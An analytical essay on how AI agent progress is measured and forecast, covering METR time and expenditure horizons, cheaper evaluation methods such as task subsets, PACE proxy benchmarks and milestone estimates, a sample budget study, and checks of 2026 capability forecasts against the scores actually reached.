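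Nobody can rerun a withdrawn model after a major change to the tasks, but an analyst can still compare it with newer models on the unchanged tasks if enough remain. Corrections could also bias the trend. If users mostly report tasks that their agents failed unfairly, the team will fix more tasks that are too strict than too lenient, and scores will drift upwards. The cheating test reduces the risk of this bias.

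### From hours to dollars

Another way to continue a series is to change the unit. METR's time horizons have become unreliable above 16 hours, and their definition has never included a limit on how much an agent may spend. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if costs grow faster than horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more on computing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this on tasks close to each model's time horizon. For the tasks the models completed, the cost was well below what a human would charge, and the ratio of model cost to human cost showed no upward trend. This only partly answers Ord's objection, because the calculation leaves out the cost of failed runs.

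METR's expenditure horizon, from July 2026, is measured in money instead of time. It is the budget at which a human starts to give better value than an agent. The measure assumes that agents find the easy improvements cheaply and then slow down, while human progress is steadier.

To calculate it, METR needs the cost of human progress and a record of what the agent achieved as it spent money. If a 1% improvement costs a human h dollars and the agent has improved the result by s(x)% after spending x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which

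s(x) = x/h

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than 2. Two of them told METR that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the contributors' code, and it combined the two sources to settle on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

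METR then ran six models once each, starting from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Experiments on rented processors accounted for most of the cost. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, meaning that with $3,300 it sped up training by about 1.3%, as much as a human would have for the same money.

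These values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times longer and moves it from second place to first. METR argues that comparisons between models should hold even if the human cost is wrong, but this table only partly supports that. Each model was run only once, so the difference between the two models could also be due to luck.

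The cost of human labor may well be higher than $2,500. One contributor estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas for his 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, more than the six improvements' average of about 23 hours.

A suitable problem needs a single continuous score, progress that is easy to verify, a fairly smooth history of improvement, and good data on the human effort behind that improvement. The agent must not have trained on the problem or seen later solutions. The starting point also shouldn't include many improvements found by other agents, because those agents will have taken the easy gains.

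These last two conditions conflict, and the conflict gets worse as a series continues. A recent starting point contains more work by agents, while an old one leaves more time for later solutions to enter the model's training data. METR found signs of contamination when it tried a much older record, and even the March record already included at least one improvement made by AI. Moving the starting point forward every year would therefore make the problem harder for each new generation of models, while keeping it fixed would make the problem easier. If METR changed the starting point, it would have to run some of the same models from both the old and the new one to link the results, as with any other benchmark.

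The expenditure horizon also has an upper limit. If agents eventually give better value than humans at every budget, the human and agent curves will never cross and the horizon will no longer exist. METR would then measure what a 1% improvement costs when agents do the work, as it now does for humans.

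## Cheap experiments that estimate agent performance

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost per task of running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A SWE-bench Verified task costs about $1.19, so one pass over all 500 costs about $595. Running 12 models four times each at that price would cost over $28,000. Most questions from ordinary tests, which need no tools, cost less than two cents each.

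The cost also depends heavily on the model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that a 50-task version of the same benchmark costs from $0.08 per task with DeepSeek R1 to $32 per task with Claude Opus 4.1.

A group with a small budget can run only some of the tasks, assuming that they represent the rest. It can also predict an agent's score on the tasks from its score on questions that are cheap to run, which assumes that the two scores are related in a new model as they were in past ones. A third option is to divide a long task into stages and measure each separately, which assumes that an agent can succeed only by completing those stages in order.

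### Running some of the tasks

The simplest way to choose a subset of tasks is at random. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with 14 other ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks. The study used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, without running any agents itself, and compared each agent's score on the chosen tasks with its score on the full benchmark.

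The table shows each method's typical error, in percentage points, when it was used to choose a fifth of the tasks. USACO is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark (tasks chosen) | Random | Spread over categories | Medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| USACO (62) | 4.2 | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (18) | 7.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (9) | 9.3 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
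| GAIA (33) | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Online Mind2Web (48) | 4.8 | 1.7 | 13.6 |

The random errors are about what chance predicts. They would be too large for comparing similar models unless every model ran the same subset.

The second method sorts tasks into categories, such as the software project they come from and the length of the instructions, and takes one from each category in turn. It beat random choice on seven of the ten benchmarks, and Asgari and colleagues report that its advantage is statistically significant. However, their test treats every agent on every benchmark as separate evidence, even though the method always picks the same tasks from a given benchmark, so one lucky selection can help all the agents at once. If each benchmark is counted once, a method with an even chance of beating random choice on each would win on at least seven of the ten about one time in six. Covering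 the categories is sensible, but the USACO result shows that the method can also go badly wrong.

Choosing the hardest tasks helps developers find bugs, but it overstates the failure rate. When a language model picked the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks it judged most difficult, agents typically failed 53 of them, compared with 27 in a random subset.

### Choosing the most informative tasks

Older work on chatbots achieved much larger savings. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber et al., 2024) found that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU. Agent benchmarks often have fewer than 500 tasks, so there is less to cut.

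One way to choose tasks is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It uses the same kind of curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, but gives each task its own values:

P(success) = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on ability. A program estimates a and b from the results of earlier agents. The amount that one run of a task reveals about θ is

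information = a²p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. If p is 0.5, the information is 0.25a². If p is 0.9, it is only 0.09a², so a tester needs nearly three such tasks to learn as much.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes an adaptive version. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks the next task that should be most informative. Models then attempt different tasks, so an analyst has to compare them using the fitted curve instead of task by task, which makes a fixed set safer for a long series.

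According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing tasks purely by how informative they are tends to select very hard tasks that resemble each other, which makes the estimate of the full score worse. The remedy is to sort tasks into bands of difficulty, give each band its fair share of the subset, and choose the most informative tasks within each band.

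*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a simpler rule, which is to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and largely preserved the order of the agents. For agents that joined the leaderboards later, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, random subsets of the same size did equally well, but on Online Mind2Web the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 for random subsets and averaged 0.92 for the selected tasks.

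The rule preserves rankings much better than scores, as the last column of the table above shows. An agent that solves 75% of a benchmark will usually score lower on a subset without the easy tasks. The rule also requires five to ten agents to run the full benchmark first.

Medium-difficulty tasks pose another problem for a series that tracks progress, because their difficulty is relative to the agents available when they were chosen. A model two generations later may solve nearly all of them. The tasks that no early agent could solve provided little information about those agents, but they leave later models room to improve.

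### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

Song and colleagues tried to avoid running agents. Their method, PACE (Proxy for Agentic Capability Evaluation), selects a small set of ordinary test questions, called a proxy benchmark, and uses a model's answers to predict its score as an agent.

The questions come from 19 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, planning, programming, calling functions and understanding images. The scores to predict come from four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (whose problem reports contain images) and SWT-Bench (in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug). Song and colleagues used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. All the agent scores came from the same harness, OpenHands.

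For each agent benchmark, PACE builds its prediction as follows:

1. Give every question a relevance score, which is the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their agent scores. A strong negative correlation counts as much as a strong positive one.
2. Summarise the whole table of models and questions by a few underlying patterns, and measure how much each question contributes to them. This contribution is the question's leverage.
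3. Make one list of the questions with the highest relevance, and another of those with the highest product of relevance and leverage. Together the lists contain 100 questions.
4. For each list, fit a linear formula that converts a model's answers into a predicted agent score, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Take a weighted average of the two predictions.

The penalty is necessary because there are far more questions than models. With 100 adjustable weights and only 13 scores to match, countless sets of weights fit perfectly, but most can't usefully predict a new model's score. Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and the weights together, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 points on other models.

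To measure the error on unseen models, Song and colleagues left out one model, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14:

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
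| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of accurate prediction. Lasso's error was only 2.8 points, but its rank correlation was 0.15, so its predictions barely reflected which models were better. The models' scores must be so close together that almost any reasonable guess has a small error. The rank correlation of 0.67 is also uncertain, because with 14 models its 95% range is about 0.2 to 0.9.

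Surprisingly, of the 100 questions chosen to estimate performance on SWE-bench Verified, 34 test understanding of web pages from images and 29 are visual puzzles, although the benchmark's software repair tasks involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the programming questions, so those questions don't distinguish between the models.

Luck may be another reason. Suppose 6 of 13 models answer a question correctly, and the question has nothing to do with agent skill. There are 1,716 ways to choose 6 models from 13, so the chance that these are the six best agents is 1 in 1,716. The question would be just as useful to PACE if they were the six worst, which doubles the chance to 1 in 858. PACE searched about 44,000 questions. If they were all like this one, about 50 would perfectly separate the strong agents from the weak ones by chance.

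Leaving out a model exposes this kind of luck, because an accidental pattern doesn't help predict the missing score. PACE's results are too good for its questions to have been selected mostly by luck. But the individual questions are weak evidence about which skills an agent needs, and Song and colleagues advise against reading much into the weight of any one question.

### What the low price leaves out

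PACE costs about a hundredth as much as getting an equally accurate prediction from a random subset of agent tasks. Running a hundred questions on a new model costs a dollar or two, compared with $595 for SWE-bench Verified.

This price excludes the cost of building the proxy. Answering all of the almost 60,000 questions in the 19 source benchmarks would cost about $890 at the listed prices for Sonnet 4.5, and running the four agent benchmarks once would cost about $1,270. Doing both for 14 models at those prices would cost about $30,000. Song and colleagues avoided part of this cost by using agent scores that were already public. Building a proxy is worth the cost for a developer checking hundreds of checkpoints, but not for a group comparing a few models once.

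A proxy is also easier to game than the benchmark it replaces. If the 100 questions are public, a developer can train on them and raise the predicted score without improving the agent. Song and colleagues suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping them private.

### Why leaving out one model is an easy test

Leaving out one model at a time tests whether PACE can estimate an existing model's performance from other existing models, which is easier than predicting the performance of a later, stronger one.

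When Song and colleagues leave out Claude Opus 4.5, the 13 remaining models include its successor, Opus 4.6, just as K2.5 remains when they leave out Kimi K2. A forecaster would not have had the newer model's results when the older one came out. The missing model also usually lies between weaker and stronger ones, so predicting its score usually requires only interpolation. For each agent benchmark, only one of the 14 rounds leaves out the strongest model.

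The average can hide a failure in that round. If the error were 3 points for 13 of the models and 14 points for the strongest, the average would still be 3.8 points.

The 100 questions also cannot distinguish between future models that answer them all correctly, even if one is a much better agent. The relationship between question scores and agent scores can change too. If developers begin to train heavily on long tasks with tools, agent scores may rise while answers to ordinary questions stay the same, and a formula fitted to older models would not predict the improvement.

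Earlier work on chatbots found the same weakness. *Anchor Points* (2023) found that predictions from a few questions were less accurate for models that behaved unlike the ones used for calibration. Calibrating on several model families helped. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that accuracy fell significantly as the new model's answers differed more from those of the calibration models. Song and colleagues accept this limit and recommend updating the calibration models periodically.

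A proper test would choose the questions and fit the formula using only models released before a certain date, then predict the performance of models released afterwards. Until PACE passes such a test, it is better suited to screening models similar to those already measured than to tracking the frontier. Fine-tuning small models before testing them is another cheap way to predict agent performance, but it needs the same test.

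### Measuring a long task in stages

Some successes are too rare to observe directly. If an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 1,000 runs on average to see one success. This matters for dangerous tasks, where even a small chance of success may be unacceptable.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a shortcut in 2024. They divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed everything before it, and measure how often it reaches the next. The chance of completing the whole task is the product:

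P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose a task has three stages of equal length and the agent completes each 10% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each stage will see about 10 successes per stage, and multiplying the three measured success rates will estimate the chance of completing the whole task with a typical error of about half its value. The same money would pay for 100 attempts at the whole task, which would have a 90% chance of producing no successes.

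*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proved that milestones never increase the variance of the estimate if an agent really must complete them all in order. The researchers tested the method on ten tasks that agents using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o solve often enough to measure directly, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. They chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should favour the method.

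When they counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, the estimates were good. The measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task. When they counted every run with the right final answer, as most benchmarks do, it fell outside for seven of the ten, and the estimates were usually too low. Five of the tasks show the range:

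| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone method counts only one route to the answer, so it underestimates agents that complete the parts in a different order, skip one, or get an intermediate value wrong and still finish correctly. This bias could be larger in real projects, which allow many more routes than these short exercises. If newer models are better at finding their own routes, the method will underestimate them more than older models and make progress look too slow.

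The last column comes from a fallback for tasks where the agent can't get from one milestone to the next. At every step, the model produces several possible continuations, listed in order of the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the first continuation is useful. Eight such steps give (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, which is the estimate for the doubling task, although the agent completed that task 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for decisions about safety.

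Failures at every milestone can look like stronger evidence than they are. Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini 1.0 models on the task "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Each model failed all ten attempts at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports an upper bound on the chance of success of less than 1 in 2,700. Under similar statistical assumptions, forty failed attempts at the whole task would give a bound of only about 1 in 12. The reported bound is much lower because it multiplies four separate estimates, which is valid only if the agent must pass all four milestones to complete the task.

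*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* adds that a prepared starting point may differ from the state an agent would reach by itself. A tidy project prepared by a human could be easier to continue than the agent's own half-finished work, which would bias the estimate upwards.

The assumptions are most likely to hold when the task fixes the order of the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The prompt prescribes a strategy, so the correct position and move are known for every step. The researchers can therefore estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps.

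Milestones can also give partial credit without multiplication. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of agents in Minecraft, people watched runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated them from 1 to 5. Runs that completed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that completed none averaged below 3. A series could plot the share of milestones completed alongside the success rate to show progress on tasks that no model yet finishes.

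*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by stopping a run once further steps seem unlikely to change the agent's grade. It can use records of earlier agents to predict this. If new models are better than those agents at recovering from a bad start, the method might stop runs that would have succeeded.

### A small study for about $3,400

An outside group could use a subset of tasks to estimate, for example, how many points a year leading models have improved at repairing software when run in one harness with a fixed budget.

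The group picks 12 models, released about two months apart, using a rule that it writes down before seeing any scores. The rule might be to take the highest-ranked model on a public index at each date, to avoid mixing small models with large ones. Companies have withdrawn some models, so the group may have to use second choices for some of the early dates.

The study then uses 60 tasks, 12 in each of five difficulty bands, ranging from tasks that almost every agent solves to tasks that almost none solve. It can sort them using published results from agents outside the study, so that luck in its own runs doesn't affect the choice. Someone should check that each task's reference solution passes and that the instructions mention everything the tests require, especially in the hardest band.

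Each model attempts each task four times in the same harness. The group limits steps and tokens rather than dollars so that price cuts don't affect the comparison. The 2,880 runs (12 × 60 × 4) would cost about $3,400 at $1.19 each, or about $9,400 at $3.26 each, the median cost per task for SWE-bench Verified in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. The group should therefore try a few tasks with its most expensive model before committing to the full set.

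The group first runs the 11 older models, fixes any problems with the harness, and repeats the affected runs. It then fits a line to the scores and writes down a prediction for the newest model before running it. Running that model costs about $290.

### What the study can and cannot detect

Precision depends on how much results vary, which the group won't know in advance. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and the true gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points.

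A single model's score has a standard error of 4.6 points as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks. The gap between two models has a standard error of 4.5 points. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points but only about a 20% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, so it can distinguish generations of models but not two competing models released in the same month.

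The precision of the trend also depends on how far the models' true scores lie from a straight line, for example because one developer is ahead of another. If this scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope from 11 models has a standard error of 3.4 points a year. A measured rise of 20 points a year would have a 95% range of about 12 to 28. The study would usually detect a true rise of 11 points a year or more.

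It could not show whether progress had sped up. If the models were split into an earlier and a later half, the difference between the two slopes would have a standard error of about 14 points a year, so even a change from 15 to 30 points a year would usually go undetected.

The prediction for the newest model would have a 95% range of about 16 points either way. A score outside that range would suggest that the trend had changed or that the model was unusual. A score inside it would only weakly support the line, since many other lines would also be consistent with that score.

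### When to trade runs for tasks

The group can divide each model's 240 runs differently at the same price. Under the same assumptions, the standard errors in points are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | One model's score | Gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 120 | 2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 240 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

More tasks always improve precision, but beyond 60 the benefit for comparing models is small. If sound tasks already exist, the group should use 120 tasks with two runs each. If it has to write or check every task itself, 60 is a reasonable compromise. Reporting pass^4 also requires four runs per task.

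Repeated runs are least useful on tasks far beyond a model's ability. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent succeeded in only 10 of 664 further attempts at those tasks.

A group can save money by running each task twice and continuing only if the results differ, but this biases the scores. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, it will fail both runs 81% of the time, and the group will then record a success rate of 0%. On average, the recorded rate will be 6.4%. On easy tasks, the recorded rate will be too high. The group can avoid this bias by using results from models outside the study to decide how many runs each task gets.

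Adding models improves the trend estimate more than adding runs. Doubling the runs for the 11 models would cost about $3,100 and reduce the standard error of the slope only from 3.4 to 3.2 points a year. For the same money, the group could add 11 more models from the same period, if enough suitable ones exist, and reduce the standard error to 2.5.

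## Forecasting the next models and checking the forecasts

Researchers can also use a series of past scores to forecast how the next models will score. Anyone can check such a forecast once its date has passed, and several published between 2024 and 2026 can now be checked.

### From past scores to a forecast

The analyst first chooses an input that rises with benchmark scores and is easier to predict. The release date is the simplest choice because dates don't need to be forecast. Training compute is another option, but most leading companies no longer publish it. The analyst can also use a measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, this index predicts individual benchmark scores well, although the analyst then has to forecast the index too.

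The next step is to fit a curve. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so forecasters usually prefer the S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a × input + b)

If the input is the date, this curve multiplies the odds of success by the same factor every year. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% in January 2024 and 40% in January 2025. The odds rose from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. The middle column of this table continues at that rate. The last column assumes that 16% of tasks are impossible, so the curve levels off at 84%.

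| January | Straight line | Curve up to 100% | Curve up to 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 64% | 61% |
| 2027 | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| 2028 | 100% | 93% | 80% |

All three pass through the same two scores. They barely differ one year ahead, but three years ahead they are up to 20 points apart.

Finally, the analyst puts an interval around the forecast. A common method is to refit the curve thousands of times, each time to models drawn at random from the table with repeats allowed, and take the middle 95% of the resulting forecasts. This interval shows how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the table. It doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that a new training method will change the trend.

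### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used general capability as the input to their forecasts. Researchers had usually studied how performance grows with size by training one family of models at several sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the scores of 77 existing base models from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

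Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so a model's eight scores contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis removes it by finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If three models score 30, 50 and 70 on one test and 40, 60 and 80 on another, one component is enough to reproduce all six scores.

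In the real data, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation, so computation alone predicts capability poorly across families.

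Ruan and colleagues then predicted performance on a harder test from a model's three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The fitting program sets the weights β, the constant α and the ceiling h. The ceiling must be between 0.8 and 1, and it came out as 1 in most experiments.

For agents, they tested models trained to follow instructions on two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They hid the top 10% of models on each collection, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and fitted the curve to the rest. The predictions were accurate, although the hidden models scored more than 10 points higher than those used for the fit. HumanEval, the programming test, had a large weight on both collections.

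This is encouraging but rests on only three predictions. Ruan and colleagues also divided the models by strength instead of by date. The fit included Llama 2, from July 2023, so nobody could have made this prediction before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The method also needs the new model's scores on ordinary tests, as PACE does, so it can estimate how well an existing model will perform as an agent, but not when a model with that ability will arrive.

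Their stronger test used ordinary tasks, such as multiplying two-digit numbers and unscrambling words. In May 2024 they published their fitted curves and promised to check them four months later. By September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B, far larger than the models used for the fit. The curves predicted the new results accurately. Because they had published the curves first, they could not have adjusted them to fit those results.

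### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast agents that didn't exist yet, so they needed an input whose future value they could estimate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, they compared training computation with release date. From each, they predicted the benchmark score either directly or by first predicting a measure of general capability and converting it into a score. They measured capability in two ways, with the first principal component and with the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers. A model rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

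Two inputs and three routes make six methods. Pimpale and colleagues tested them with a backtest, which fits a method to earlier models and predicts later ones whose scores are already known. They sorted 38 open models by release date into four groups. Each method learned from the first group and predicted the second, then learned from the first two and predicted the third, and finally learned from the first three and predicted the fourth. The predictions covered six question-and-answer benchmarks and counted only models that set a new record. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error:

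| Route to the benchmark score | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through the principal component did best, but its 1.3-point difference from the Elo route could easily be luck, given how few record-setting models there were. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo route for their forecasts because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

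The backtest was also much easier than the real forecast. Some of its test periods were only two months long, and none of the six benchmarks involved agents. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about longer periods, but they needed to forecast almost a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Their simple harness provided a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor, and allowed up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. METR supplied the scores for RE-Bench. A RE-Bench score of 0 is the performance of the code the agent starts with, and 1 is the level human experts set.

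A rough version of their calculation needs only two models. GPT-3.5, which they date to March 2022, had an Elo rating of 1106 and solved 5% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and solved 34.2%. The rating rose by 83 points a year between the two, and at that rate it would reach about 1421 in January 2026, 86 points above o1's. The log odds of success rose by 0.01 per Elo point, so 86 more points would raise them from o1's −0.65 to 0.21, which is a score of 55%. The full calculation gave 54%.

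With only two models, the Elo rating cancels out, and going straight from date to log odds gives the same answer. The rating matters in the full calculation because the line from date to rating uses only the record-setting models, while the curve from rating to score uses all the models. However, rating predicts score only loosely. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were one Elo point apart, but they solved 20.6% and 33.1% of the tasks, respectively.

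A skilled developer could also get much more out of a model than the simple harness did. The best public harness using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%, nearly twice as much. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a second forecast that added the best scores from public leaderboards. The dates in the last two columns assume this better elicitation, except for RE-Bench, which had no such scores.

| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best public harness, January 2026 | Date of strong performance | 95% range |
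|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

### The scores agents reached

A survey collected forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, on the same three benchmarks and two others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table include o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

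| Benchmark | Start | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best public result on SWE-bench Verified, in any harness, would be 87%. The actual figure was 80.9%, so the forecast was 6 points too high, which is within the typical error of 9.5 points in their backtest. Their Cybench forecast of 66% was 16 points too low. Agents started 2026 at 82% on Cybench, only 8 points below the level the forecast expected them to reach in December, 90%.

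The forecast of 54% with the simple harness can't be checked directly, because there appears to be no later run in that harness. Results from other simple harnesses suggest that it was too low. Devstral-2, which Mistral released in December 2025, averaged 63.5% in the minimal nano-agent harness, and it was not the leading model. The software developer Simon Willison reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 was at the top of the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which gives every model the same system prompt. But nano-agent may allow runs longer than 50 messages, so it is unclear how far off the forecast was. The corresponding Cybench forecast of 55% can't be checked either.

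The RE-Bench forecast is harder to grade than the table suggests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, which is 0.40 above the forecast and passes the expert level about a year before the predicted date. However, that score covers only five of the seven problems, and dropping two could move the average in either direction. The starting points also differ, since Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.61, while the highest score for that model in the data that Pimpale and colleagues used is 0.51. Differences in measurement may therefore account for about a quarter of the 0.40 gap.

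The forecast was too low even if the record at the end of 2025 was 1.13, and the true record may have been higher. Epoch AI suspects that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass-or-fail results from METR's records, in which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62% of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 35% each. These results support the suspicion for Opus 4.5, though they use a different measure from the forecast.

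The survey forecasts were about as accurate as the formula's on two benchmarks and far more accurate on RE-Bench. Three benchmarks are too few to show that people's forecasts are generally more accurate than the formula's, especially since many respondents were extrapolating from past scores themselves.

### A panel forecast of the time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

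On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the record was already too low, since a record can only rise. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes above the new result, with almost eight months left in the forecast period.

The panel had expected progress to slow. It forecast that the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means one doubling every seven months. AISI had put the doubling time at 4.2 months, and two doublings at that rate would have brought the horizon to 6 hours. In a longer forecast, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Continued growth from Mythos Preview at AISI's rate would reach 8 hours before the end of 2026.

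The final grade depends on how METR measures newer models. Metavert found in early October that METR had logged no update to its chart since 8 May. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues uses a new set of tasks, so a horizon measured on them would differ slightly in meaning from the one the panel was asked to forecast. If no comparable measurement appears, the record could stay near 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would then look accurate even if the best models could do much longer tasks.

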